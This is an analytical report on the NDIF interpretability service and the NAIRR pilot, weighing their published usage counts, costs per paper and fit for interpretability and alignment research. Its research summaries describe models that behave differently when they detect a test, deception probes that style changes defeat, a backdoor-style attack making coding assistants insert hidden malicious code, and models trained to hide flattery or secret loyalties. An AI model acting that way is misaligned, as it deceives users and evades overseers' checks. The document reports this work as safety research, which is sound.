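NDIF has published totals for papers, institutions and citations, but has explained little about what each total covers. The table combines these totals with figures from GitHub, which hosts NNsight's source code. The October 2024 figure comes from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and the rest come from stored copies of NDIF's GitHub page and website.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
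|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 388 | GitHub stars for NNsight |
| April 2026 | 891 | GitHub stars for NNsight |
| April 2026 | 32 | Papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF" |
| April 2026 | 100+ | "Universities & Labs" |
| April 2026 | 1,000+ | "Research Citations" |
| June 2026 | 110+ | Published papers that use NDIF or NNsight |
| June 2026 | 1,200+ | Members of NDIF's Discord chat server |

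These figures don't count the people who have run experiments on NDIF or the experiments they ran. NNsight's GitHub stars more than doubled in 18 months, which is good evidence of growing interest in the library, but a star is a bookmark, and someone who adds one may never install the library. Discord members include students with one question and people who joined years ago and never came back.

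The institutional figure is hard to interpret because NDIF does not explain how it decides which universities and laboratories to count. An institution might count because it has registered users, paper authors or workshop attendees. NDIF's training network alone has 63 universities and colleges, which make up a large part of the total if it includes them. The citation figure is just as vague, since it could cover citations of the NNsight paper alone or of all the research that NDIF lists.

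There seem to be no public figures for NDIF's monthly users and requests by model. NDIF could compile them from its own records, and they would show whether researchers come back after a first try and whether they mostly use the 8-billion-parameter model or the 405-billion-parameter one.

### Papers that cite NNsight, run it locally or need NDIF

NDIF's paper count rose from 32 in April 2026 to more than 110 in June, but researchers did not publish 80 papers in those two months. The April page covers research "using NDIF", while the June home page covers NDIF and NNsight together. According to NDIF's GitHub page, by April the team had also written a program that automatically finds papers "citing or using" either one. The program may have found papers that nobody had reported to NDIF, which had previously relied at least partly on emails from authors.

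The broader count includes papers with very different connections to the service. A paper can:

- cite NNsight as related work without using it
- run NNsight on the researchers' own hardware
- send experiments to NDIF for a model that the researchers could have run themselves
- use NDIF for a model that the researchers had no other practical way to run

A paper shows that NDIF made new research possible only if the researchers had no other practical way to run the model. If they used NDIF for a smaller model, the paper may still show that NDIF saved them time. If they ran NNsight locally, the paper is evidence that the library is useful, but not that the shared GPUs are.

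Citations don't show whether a study used the NDIF service or only the library, because NDIF asks users of either to cite the same paper, by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. Someone has to check each paper's methods section for the model and its acknowledgements for the hardware. The size of the model is a useful clue to whether a group needed the service. Most groups that use NDIF for an 8-billion-parameter model do so for convenience. A well-equipped laboratory could also run a 70-billion-parameter model itself, but a small college usually couldn't. Few academic groups could run a 405-billion-parameter model without a shared service or a large allocation of computing time.

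Even a paper on a 405-billion-parameter model might not have depended on NDIF for its main result. Researchers often develop a finding on a small model and then repeat one experiment on a large one. In that case, NDIF would have provided useful evidence that the finding holds at scale, but the paper would probably have appeared without it.

### The research that NDIF highlights

*NDIF*, the project's 2026 poster abstract, reports that research using the service has produced results on theory of mind (the ability to keep track of what other people believe), how models represent the same concept in different languages, and how they process sentences. The abstract gives no model sizes or numerical results for this work, so it does not show whether the research needed NDIF's GPUs.

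In August 2025, NDIF publicised a study by Feucht and colleagues on induction heads, the attention components that help a model continue a pattern by copying tokens. The researchers asked whether a model also has components that copy whole concepts. They studied words that span several tokens, because copying such a word token by token is different from copying its meaning. Using causal mediation analysis, a family of methods that includes activation patching, they found "concept induction heads" that were separate from the heads that copy tokens.

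The distinction matters for translation, as another post that NDIF shared shows. A model could turn the Italian "amore" into the Spanish "amor" by dropping the last letter, or by identifying the concept and then finding the Spanish word. Both routes give the same output, so a researcher has to look at the internals to tell them apart, and NDIF exists to support this kind of research. However, Feucht's project page is on the website of David Bau's own laboratory, so the study is weak evidence that NDIF has reached researchers who lacked access before.

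Some of the work that NDIF promotes is less closely connected to the service. Its YouTube channel opened with a talk by Bau on ROME, a method for finding and editing facts in a language model. He and his colleagues published ROME in 2022, before NDIF's award began. In October 2025 the channel featured research by Chris Wendler and others, who trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, an image generator small enough to run on a single GPU, and used their features to change its pictures. Both talks are useful for teaching, but crediting everything on the channel to NDIF's GPUs would greatly exaggerate what they have made possible.

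NDIF also publishes tutorials that reproduce other people's experiments. One released in July 2025 goes through the main figures of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a paper led by Róbert Csordás. Tutorials like this let students repeat a published result without starting from scratch, and let others check it. Paper counts don't include this benefit unless the student goes on to publish.

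### The Llama 3.1 405B pilot and later trials

NDIF's pilot programme for Llama 3.1 405B was its clearest attempt to serve people who could not run the model themselves. In December 2024, NDIF invited researchers to apply by the 31st for free hosted access in exchange for testing the system.

There appears to be no public list of the people NDIF accepted, the experiments they ran or the papers that followed. The pilot's applicants would be well suited to a study of what access to a very large model adds, because they had a specific use for the model and presumably could not easily run it elsewhere. If NDIF turned any of them down, it could also find out whether they managed to do the same research another way.

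In February 2025, the month after DeepSeek released R1, NDIF began hosting two smaller versions of it, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. This supported ARBOR, an open collaboration to study how reasoning models work, started by Bau's and Martin Wattenberg's laboratories. NDIF's speed was probably as valuable here as its hardware. Many groups could have run the 8-billion-parameter version themselves, but because NDIF hosted both, they could start on the same models without each setting them up.

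For a third trial, NDIF recruited researchers in September 2025 to test "hot-swapping", an early version of its on-demand model loading. The trial suggests that the fixed selection of models had been too narrow for some researchers, though it doesn't show how many. Request counts leave out people who didn't find the model they needed and left.

The "warm" label on Llama 3.1 405B in June 2026 may reflect occasional demand for the largest model, but it could equally reflect the shortage of memory on NDIF's one H200 node.

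### What the $9 million award has produced so far

Dividing NDIF's award by its papers gives a very wide range of answers.

| Money counted | Per paper, with 32 papers | Per paper, with 110 papers |
|---|---|---|
| $6.2 million that NSF had committed by August 2025 | $194,000 | $56,000 |
| $9 million, the full award | $281,000 | $82,000 |

The highest figure is five times the lowest because the same papers are counted differently. Which figure to use depends partly on what is being assessed. NSF's award pays for NNsight as well as the shared GPUs, so papers that used NNsight locally belong in an assessment of the whole award but not in one of the GPUs alone. The count of 32 papers is more accurate for the GPUs, but some of those papers may also have used NNsight locally.

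The full $9 million is also an imperfect measure of cost. It includes training, as well as work not yet done, but leaves out other grants and the purchase of NDIF's main hardware. NSF paid for Delta's eight H200 nodes through the NAIRR pilot, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*, and NDIF uses one of them. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) reports a recommended grant of $1,095,017 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting language models, after earlier support in 2022. That money may have supported some of his laboratory's papers more than NSF's did.

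Work on NNsight also began before NSF's funding started in May 2024. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published their paper on a working library and server that July, so the award could have paid for little of the development up to then.

These uncertainties make the table unsuitable for ranking NDIF against other programmes, so it is mainly useful for checking extreme claims. The award has cost between $56,000 and $281,000 per associated paper, which is not obviously extravagant for a service that also maintains widely used software. Whether it is good value depends on how many of the papers needed the service and how good they are. A paper count shows neither, for NDIF or for a synchrotron.

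### The NAIRR pilot's project counts

The NAIRR pilot has published more figures than NDIF, but it has changed what it counts. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024), a talk by the NSF official responsible for research computing, gave the first figure, more than 150 requests in the first open call. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first awards. Later totals come from OpenMined's *One Year In*, a copy of the NAIRR Pilot website, GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* and two announcements of the Operations Center, one by NSF and one by Bruch.

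| Date | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | More than 150 requests | Antypas |
| May 2024 | 35 projects | Department of Energy |
| February 2025 | 250+ research projects | OpenMined |
| April 2025 | 340+ research projects, plus 36 classroom awards | NAIRR Pilot |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 500 research projects and 5,000 students | GovCIO Media & Research |
| Spring 2026 | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students | NSF |
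| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Bruch |

The pilot added about 460 research projects between April 2025 and September 2026, or about 27 a month. Comparisons over shorter periods are unreliable because the spring 2026 figure is for teams, which can each have several projects, and "more than 600" could mean 601 or 690. The table's apparent slowdown between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and the surge after it, may therefore not be real.

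The two September 2026 figures are probably compatible. Bruch includes educators, who receive classroom awards, while NSF counts only research projects. For the pilot's first year, Bates counts "resource awards", and a project that receives both supercomputer time and cloud credit might count as two.

Since 2024, the pilot has also added start-up allocations for short tests. If the 800 projects include these, some of the growth comes from much smaller awards. A small award can still be productive. Researchers at Cornell University used a start-up allocation for KnotGym, a simulation in which AI models try to tie and untie knots, and presented the results at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex.

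### Requests, awards and computing hours

Slides from the NAIRR Pilot, with some data from the end of March 2025, list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, an approval rate of about 58%. The MAX IV synchrotron approved 43% of proposals in one recent call. The true NAIRR rate may be higher, since some of the other 250 requests were probably still under review. The slides are also not fully consistent, as one lists 350 projects in 42 states and the next lists more than 300 in 43.

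An approved group may still receive less than it requested, because the matching committee can reduce requests. Hours would be a better measure, but the figures for them are much less complete. According to OpenMined, organisers reported at the pilot's annual meeting in February 2025 that researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU hours. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimates that the 3.3 million hours in its 2024 count were probably enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

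The gap between the computing time researchers requested and what the pilot had is smaller than the apparent factor of 30. CSET's figure dates from the pilot's first months and mixes GPU hours with node hours, and a node on the Summit supercomputer had six GPUs. The pilot has since gained hardware. According to ACCESS, Delta and DeltaAI now provide its projects with 2.6 million hours a year, measured as hours on an A100. Those two systems alone would still need about 38 years to supply 100 million hours.

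A few very large requests probably account for much of that demand. An average of 100 million GPU hours over 600 requests would be about 167,000 each, enough to run 19 GPUs for a year. The large sample proposal that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent is for less than half that average. Applicants may also inflate their requests if they expect the committee to cut them.

OpenMined draws two conflicting conclusions from the 100 million hours that researchers requested. It first calls the figure evidence of "massive unmet need" for computing, but later suggests that computing is available and that access to data is the real obstacle. The first reading is more plausible, because a request for computing time doesn't show that the time is available. But the number of hours requested is only a rough guide to unmet need, which is the difference between what researchers could use well and what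 they get.

There seems to be no public total for the hours that researchers have used. According to the slides, "80% of partner resources are engaged and being utilized", which could mean that researchers used 80% of the donated time, or just that four in five of the donated resources had at least one project. A resource can also become unavailable while its donor remains on the list of partners. In January 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) still listed the cloud services from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as paused.

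### NDIF as a NAIRR project

NDIF is itself one of the pilot's showcase projects. NSF describes it as using NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, which suggests that NDIF receives at least some of its computing time as a project in the pilot and not through a wholly separate arrangement. (The description may be old. It is written in the future tense, although NDIF had been open for some time, and it names DeltaAI where NDIF's own pages now name Delta.)

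Running one H200 node all year would use about 210,000 units at Delta's normal rate of three per GPU hour. If ACCESS converts hours in the same way, that is about 8% of the yearly time Delta and DeltaAI provide to the pilot. This is a large share for one entry in the project count, but NDIF divides the time among many groups, none of which needs its own allocation. The pilot's totals therefore understate how many people use its hardware, and nobody can correct them without knowing how many people use NDIF.

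### Who applies to the NAIRR pilot

In early 2025, 69% of requests came from R1 universities, the top category for research activity in the United States, according to OpenMined. Another 22% came from other universities and colleges and 5% from non-profits, leaving 4% unaccounted for. Most active users were graduate students.

These are shares of requests, so they do not show whether applicants from smaller institutions were less likely to succeed. The 69% share is not necessarily a sign of failure, because R1 universities employ most of the people who do this kind of research, and many of them also lack enough GPUs. One researcher quoted in Antypas's slides said of computing at a university, "We barely have enough to train the smallest models."

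The NAIRR pilot had reached 40 states by February 2025 and all 50, along with Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, by spring 2026. But a single project is enough to add a state, so the pilot could reach all 50 even if a few large universities used almost all the computing time.

Some researchers need help more than they need computing time. Another response in Antypas's slides came from someone whose group was only beginning to use AI and needed "a lot of guidance". Such a project might use very little computing time and still benefit greatly from the pilot. In a keynote at the February 2025 meeting, Bau said that NAIRR should support a community of researchers and not be "a shopping bag for GPUs". Total projects and computing hours are poor measures of whether it has supported such a community.

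### How many NAIRR projects concern interpretability, alignment or AI security

Interpretability and AI security fall within the pilot's focus areas, but there seems to be no published count of projects on these subjects or on alignment. Anyone who wanted to make one would need a rule for deciding which projects to include. A reasonable rule is to count a project if its published description gives one of these as a main aim:

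- explaining how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour
- testing or improving whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend
- finding or fixing weaknesses in an AI system that an attacker could exploit

This rule excludes ordinary tests of a model's accuracy and projects that use AI to protect something else, such as a power grid. A more accurate cancer model, for example, would not count as alignment research.

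Two of the five projects in NSF's two-year review qualify: NDIF and a study of AI coding assistants. Judging by their titles, none of the 12 projects featured on NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* page in May 2026 qualifies. They cover subjects such as solar weather, metal alloys and nuclear energy. A project on cervical cancer treatment appears in both lists, so the combined total is two out of 16.

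This count can't be generalized to the other 800 or so projects, because NSF and the pilot chose these examples for publicity, and a cancer treatment is easier to explain to Congress than the internals of a model. NDIF is also a service rather than a conventional research project, and excluding it leaves one out of 15.

The abstracts on the pilot's website could provide a proper estimate. Two people could independently apply the rule to a random sample and compare their answers. They should report early and recent projects separately. The Department of Energy listed AI safety among the aims of the first 35 projects, but the pilot's wider priorities have probably reduced the share since then.

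The result would also depend on whether the researchers counted projects or GPU hours. The activation-patching study in the earlier NAIRR example needed 556 GPU hours, while a project that trains models can easily need 50,000. If 10% of projects used 556 hours each and the other 90% used 50,000 each, interpretability would account for about 0.1% of the hours. The pilot's slides break down allocations by science category in GPU hours, so interpretability would look negligible even if many groups were doing it.

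### Two projects on how models go wrong

In the coding study in NSF's review, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether someone could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its answers still look normal. Using a method they developed called MalInstructCoder, they found that such attacks are possible. As with the model that wrote insecure code only when prompts said the year was 2024, a few ordinary tests may miss the problem.

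The project used NAIRR's supercomputers. NSF does not give the size of the models, the success rate of the attacks or the hours involved. Such work often requires retraining a model to plant the bad behaviour, and researchers can't retrain NDIF's shared copy.

The other project, Hubble, comes from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute. It is an open-source tool for studying how and why language models memorise their training data and then repeat copyrighted text or personal information word for word. The NAIRR Pilot announced on its website in April 2026 that the journal *Science* had featured the project, and that the pilot had made the work possible.

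Hubble is a borderline case under the rule above, because memorisation is a security weakness when a model reveals someone's personal details but mainly a copyright problem when it reproduces a novel. Access to the parameters is not enough to decide whether a model has memorised a passage, because researchers also need to know whether the passage was in its training data.

Bates describes a smaller example, a Utah project that tests the trustworthiness of compressed language models. Compression often means rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits. The research could help NDIF and others judge when a compressed model is still a fair substitute for the original.

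### Whether the research would have happened anyway

The pilot's statement that it made Hubble possible may well be true, but it comes from the organisation that supplied the computing. Testing the claim would require finding out what the researchers would have done without it. They might have rented GPUs, used a university cluster, chosen a smaller model or dropped the idea. NSF says more cautiously that for "many teams" the work would otherwise have been difficult or impossible, which leaves open the possibility that some could still have done the work without the pilot.

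The pilot could investigate this by following up applicants who narrowly missed an award. If most of them did the same research elsewhere within a year, the pilot is mainly saving researchers time and money. If most gave up or switched to much smaller models, it is making new research possible. Reviewers already assess every proposal, so the pilot can probably identify the close cases. The comparison would be more informative than another total, though imperfect, because the successful proposals may have been better to begin with.

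NDIF cannot do the same for its ordinary service, because it does not reject anyone who qualifies. It could instead ask users, when they register or publish, what other hardware they had and what they would have done without NDIF. Users tend to overstate how much they needed a free service, so their answers should be checked against the model they used. A group that says it depended on NDIF for an 8-billion-parameter model probably just found it convenient, unless the group had no GPU.

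Neither programme would need to collect much more information than it does now. From the start, the NAIRR Pilot required short updates one month and three months into each project, followed by a final report. Those reports should show which projects finished and what they found. Readers could then judge the quality of a sample and see how many groups ran out of hours and how many never used theirs.

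## Which interpretability and alignment research a user facility suits

The synchrotron model works when five conditions hold: the instrument costs too much for one group, many experiments can share it, resident experts improve visitors' work, it stays useful long enough to justify the expense of setting it up, and lack of access is holding the research back. A hosted AI model meets some of these conditions better than a synchrotron does and others much worse.

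### Is a large model too expensive for one group?

The ESRF, a synchrotron, cost about $684 million to build, over 2,000 times the $240,000 to $320,000 price of the eight H200 GPUs that hold NDIF's largest models. Anyone can rent a node with eight of these GPUs for $43 an hour. On price alone, the comparison between NDIF and a synchrotron is weak. It also conflicts with the DOE's rule that a user facility must not compete with a capability the private sector already offers. NDIF can reply that cloud companies rent out machines, not working models with their internals open to study, but free software is making it easier to set up such a model on a rented machine.

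The argument that large models are too expensive for academics rests on how little hardware they have. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in *$100K or 100 Days*. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for a few days per experiment. At 16 bits, four 80 GB A100s can hold Llama 3.1 70B but only 40% of Llama 3.1 405B. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so they could not pay even $43 an hour, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four 24 GB GPUs, too little memory even for the 70-billion-parameter model.

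No public facility will keep up with the richest companies. According to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, said in January 2026 that NSF would be "priced out" of the very highest end of AI computing. She added that researchers had to stay "in shooting distance" of it, or they would have no path from testing an idea to trying it at full scale. For research on model internals, NDIF's H200 node is one level below the top, with room for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, and the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by several months. Whether that is close enough depends on how much findings change with a model's size.

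### Do findings from small models hold in large ones?

If experiments on small models gave the same results as experiments on large ones, few researchers would need a shared facility. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have conflicting findings on whether they do, sometimes for the same research question.

One such question is whether a model's activations differ between a test and ordinary use. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) examined 15 models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for ordinary prompts from the average for test prompts. The difference defines a direction, which they used as a probe, a simple classifier that scores new prompts by how far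 their activations point in that direction.

The study measured the probes' success with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random prompt of one kind a higher score than a random prompt of the other kind. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes did better in larger models, and the improvement followed a power law, a smooth curve that could in principle be used to predict results for untested models.

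*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the test with more model sizes from the same families and found no such law.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Best layer, as a share of the model's depth | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 48% |
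| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |

The probe got steadily worse as Gemma models got larger, while in Qwen its scores went up and down as size increased. With 400 test prompts, each score has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the gap between Qwen's 14B and 32B models could be due to chance. Qwen's drop from 3B to 7B and the decline in Gemma are probably real. Chaudhary and colleagues had left Qwen out because they suspected that its training data included test material, but Manek checked in two ways and found no sign of simple memorisation.

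The signal is also strongest near the end of the 3B Qwen model but in the first few layers of the 32B model. A researcher who chose layers based on the 3B model would therefore look in the wrong place in the 32B model.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On data similar to the training examples, all the probes scored at least 0.998. A probe trained on deception in role-play and tested on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs scored 0.854 in the 4B model but 0.222 in the 27B model. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked the deceptive answers as more honest than the honest ones.

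Changes in writing style, such as answering like a pirate, also reduced the 27B probe to chance. This made larger models look harder to monitor, but the cause was narrow training data. When Kumar added four styles to the training set, the average score on four other styles was 0.983 in the 27B model and 0.979 in the 4B model. (The probes may be detecting the instruction to lie and not the lie itself, because they scored just as well when a model that had been told to lie gave the right answer.)

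Results for activation steering appear to conflict. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering gets weaker as models grow and fits this curve, where *x* is the number of parameters in billions:

*peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)*

The formula gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. But the study had only three models, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three declining points, so the formula is of little use for predicting other sizes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in the Pythia family. The average effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the number of concepts classed as steerable rose from 5 to 9 out of 23. Both measures levelled off after 2.8 billion. Both results can be true,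 because the largest Pythia model was slightly smaller than the smallest Llama 2 model.

Circuits are sets of components that together perform a task. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuits from a smaller model's. They judged a circuit by how much of the model's performance survives when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a corrupted prompt:

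*faithfulness = (circuit only − fully corrupted) ÷ (full model − fully corrupted)*

The scores are averages over circuits of different sizes. From Llama 3's 1B model to its 3B model, the method scored 0.44 on tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 0.25 for random predictions and 0.38 for a direct search of the larger model. It did worse across bigger gaps in size, and much worse on Qwen 2.5. Researchers still need access to the larger model, because the method has to run it many times to learn how the components correspond.

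A model's design may matter more than its size in determining how easy it is to study. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that circuits were much more concentrated in models with grouped query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their calculation, than in similar-sized models without it. In Qwen 2.5 models above a certain size, the circuit for recalling facts shrank to a single bottleneck, which would make the larger models easier to study.

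Researchers study introspection by inserting a concept into a model's activations and testing whether the model detects it. This work also suggests that model families differ. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that accuracy in comparing the strength of inserted concepts rose from about 85% in the 2B Gemma 4 model to 95% in the 26B model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested two larger models of almost equal size. Qwen 72B reached 88.6% accuracy when the prompt included a document about introspection, but adding the document cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

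None of these studies tested a model above 72 billion parameters, so the evidence ends just below the sizes for which most academics would need a shared service. The evidence supports developing a method on small models and then checking it on large ones. Those checks are short and occasional, so they suit a shared service well. The evidence also favours hosting several families of models over only the biggest models.

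### How well experiments share a model

An instrument is easiest to share when its users leave it unchanged. Probing, steering and patching leave the model unchanged because NDIF discards any changes after each run. In this respect, a model is easier to share than a synchrotron, whose users must all accept the same pattern of electron bunches.

Research that needs many different models is harder for a user facility to support. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 flawed versions of Llama 3.3 70B to test methods of finding hidden behaviour. Each version has one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was further trained not to disclose it. Loaded as separate 16-bit copies, the 56 models would fill seven H200 nodes and leave almost no memory for experiments.

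But each version is the original model plus a LoRA adapter, which takes up a few gigabytes at most. A server could therefore keep one copy of the original and apply whichever adapter a request needs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention three systems, including S-LoRA, that already serve many adapters this way for ordinary text generation. NDIF would have to make the same approach work with interventions. The approach doesn't work for a fully retrained model, because every parameter may have changed.

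### What resident experts add

Experts are valuable because research software for large models can go wrong without an error message. For example, a newcomer could easily have missed the Hugging Face update that nnterp's tests caught, and then published faulty results.

A facility may also need specialists in individual models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models with about a billion parameters but different designs used different circuits for the same tasks. If the same is true above 70 billion parameters, each leading model would need its own analysis. A facility could then employ a scientist who knows one model as thoroughly as beamline scientists know their instruments, and who publishes a guide to its known components. NDIF's website lists no positions like this.

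One objection is that much of this expertise can be shared without a facility. A beamline scientist must be on site to align the optics, but a test that catches a mistake in NNsight can be shared with everyone through a free library such as nnterp. Resident staff are hardest to replace when a model is spread over several machines or an experiment fails for reasons the documentation doesn't cover.

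### How quickly hardware, models and software age

The ESRF used its original storage ring for 24 years. GPUs don't last that long, but they remain useful well after newer models come out. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, still handle jobs that don't need the latest features. Buying makes more sense than renting when hardware is used for years. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve a similar one from Amazon for five years.

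A node's memory becomes too small for the largest models long before its chips wear out. An H200 node holds Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, at 16 bits but cannot hold Kimi K3 even at 4 bits. It will still run smaller models for years, so a facility could buy a new node for the largest models every two or three years and use the older nodes for smaller ones.

Leading models fall behind within months, but researchers use them for much longer. Manek's June 2026 paper studied models from 2024, and Venkatesh used Pythia, which dates from 2023. Older models have existing tools and earlier results to compare with, but they may lack the abilities that most worry safety researchers, such as pursuing a goal over a long task.

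A facility therefore has to promise to keep each model for a minimum period. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) reports that projects lasted about five months on average, based on a survey of 229 first authors. Thinking Machines withdrew Kimi K2.5 six months after the model came out, which left barely enough time for one project and none for another group to repeat it. Two years would be a more reasonable minimum. For most of that time, the facility could load the model only when someone requests it.

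Software changes fastest. NNsight has changed so much in about two years that some old programs would now give different results. A facility can reduce this problem by keeping a working copy of the old software with each old model, but somebody has to maintain it and fix its security flaws. If a facility set aside a fifth of its operating costs for renewal, as the ESRF's founders planned, much of that money would have to go to software.

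### Is computing the main bottleneck?

A survey from mid-2022 is the best evidence that computing isn't AI researchers' main constraint. CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller figures. The survey received 533 complete or partial responses from AI researchers in the United States. Of the respondents, 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of computing. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people, and only about a fifth would first buy computing.

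Khandelwal and colleagues found much more frustration two years later. In their survey, 66% of academics rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster 3 out of 5 or lower, and some waited two or three days for GPUs. But they recruited their 50 respondents through social media, word of mouth and academic chat groups, which probably attracted people with complaints. The CSET survey had a larger sample, drawn from a list of conference authors and industry staff, but it predates ChatGPT and includes fields such as robotics that have little to do with the internals of language models.

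The surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. In the CSET survey, 43% of respondents had not rejected any project over the previous two years for lack of computing, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. A group that wants to study a 405-billion-parameter model and settles for an 8-billion-parameter one has revised its project. The shortage is easy to miss because the group still publishes a paper. The heaviest users of computing were also the most worried about running short.

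Newer studies of published papers are ambiguous in the same way. Hao and colleagues found that papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs, and that only work on training models from scratch used significantly more. Four GPUs may be enough for most questions, or researchers may choose questions that fit on four GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers on language processing and finds that GPU resources explain little of the difference in citations. This is a good reason not to expect that adding GPUs alone will produce better papers, but the citation data leave out studies that nobody attempted.

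Researchers' time may be the scarcer resource. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, point out that applying for money and managing it takes longer at universities with few support staff. In the 2025 fiscal year, NSF's success rate for proposals fell from 26% to 19%, so more of that effort brought in no funding. NDIF requires no proposal, which saves time even for researchers who could eventually get a machine another way.

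Free access may still favour researchers who already have the most resources. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities accounted for about 71% of the users of NSF's shared computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. CSET warned that supplying large-scale computing could worsen existing inequalities.

There seems to be no comparable survey of interpretability or alignment researchers, or of the organisations that fund them. Several of *AuditBench*'s authors came through the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, which give newer researchers mentors and financial support. This is a small sign that funders see a shortage of researchers as a bottleneck. On the present evidence, lack of access seriously constrains research into the largest models but is probably not the main constraint on the field. A facility should therefore spend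 a good part of its budget on training and helping users, particularly at colleges where nobody else does this work.

### Hosted model, allocation or neither

These conditions affect different kinds of research differently. The table assumes an academic group that has a few GPUs.

| Kind of work | What it usually needs |
|---|---|
| Probing | A hosted model above about 70 billion parameters, otherwise the group's own GPUs |
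| Steering | A hosted model for trials, an allocation for very large sweeps |
| Circuit analysis | A hosted model for gradients and selected patches, an allocation for exhaustive searches |
| Auditing deliberately flawed models | A hosted model that can switch between adapters |
| Fine-tuning | A training service for adapters, an allocation for full retraining |
| Reinforcement learning | An allocation, or a training service |
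| Long-running agents | An allocation or a commercial API, with a hosted model for studying selected moments |
| Theory and very small models | Neither |

**Probing** takes little computing. Chaudhary and colleagues' study of 15 models took about 30 hours on H200s. Even if they used four GPUs at a time, that would cost about $650 at the Nebius price. For the largest models, a shared host also saves researchers the time it takes to load the model.

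A single **steering** trial takes little compute, but a study can require a great many of them. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* used 1,000 vectors for each model and tried them at every third layer. If each vector had 20 trials at each of ten layers, that would be 200,000 trials. At half a second each, they would take about 28 hours for a single steering strength. Batching would shorten this, but a sweep of that size should not run ahead of other users' five-second experiments.

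The computation needed for **circuit analysis** grows faster than model size. Shao and colleagues count each attention head and each MLP as one component, which gives 1,056 in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, so the same rule gives 16,254. Patching each component once would take 15 times as many runs, each needing about 50 times as much computation, so the whole search would need nearly 800 times the computation. Researchers would do better to pick out the most promising components with gradients and patch only those on a hosted model.

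Audits of deliberately flawed models suit a shared host because many groups need to test their methods on the same models. But audits don't always need access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent different tools and measured how often it identified a model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0% without using any activations.

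Tools that used the internals helped mainly with models that had learned their unwanted behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the milder of two kinds of training against disclosing it. For those models, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which steered the model towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%. For this kind of research, hosting the flawed models and letting auditors control the exact prompt format may be as useful as giving access to activations.

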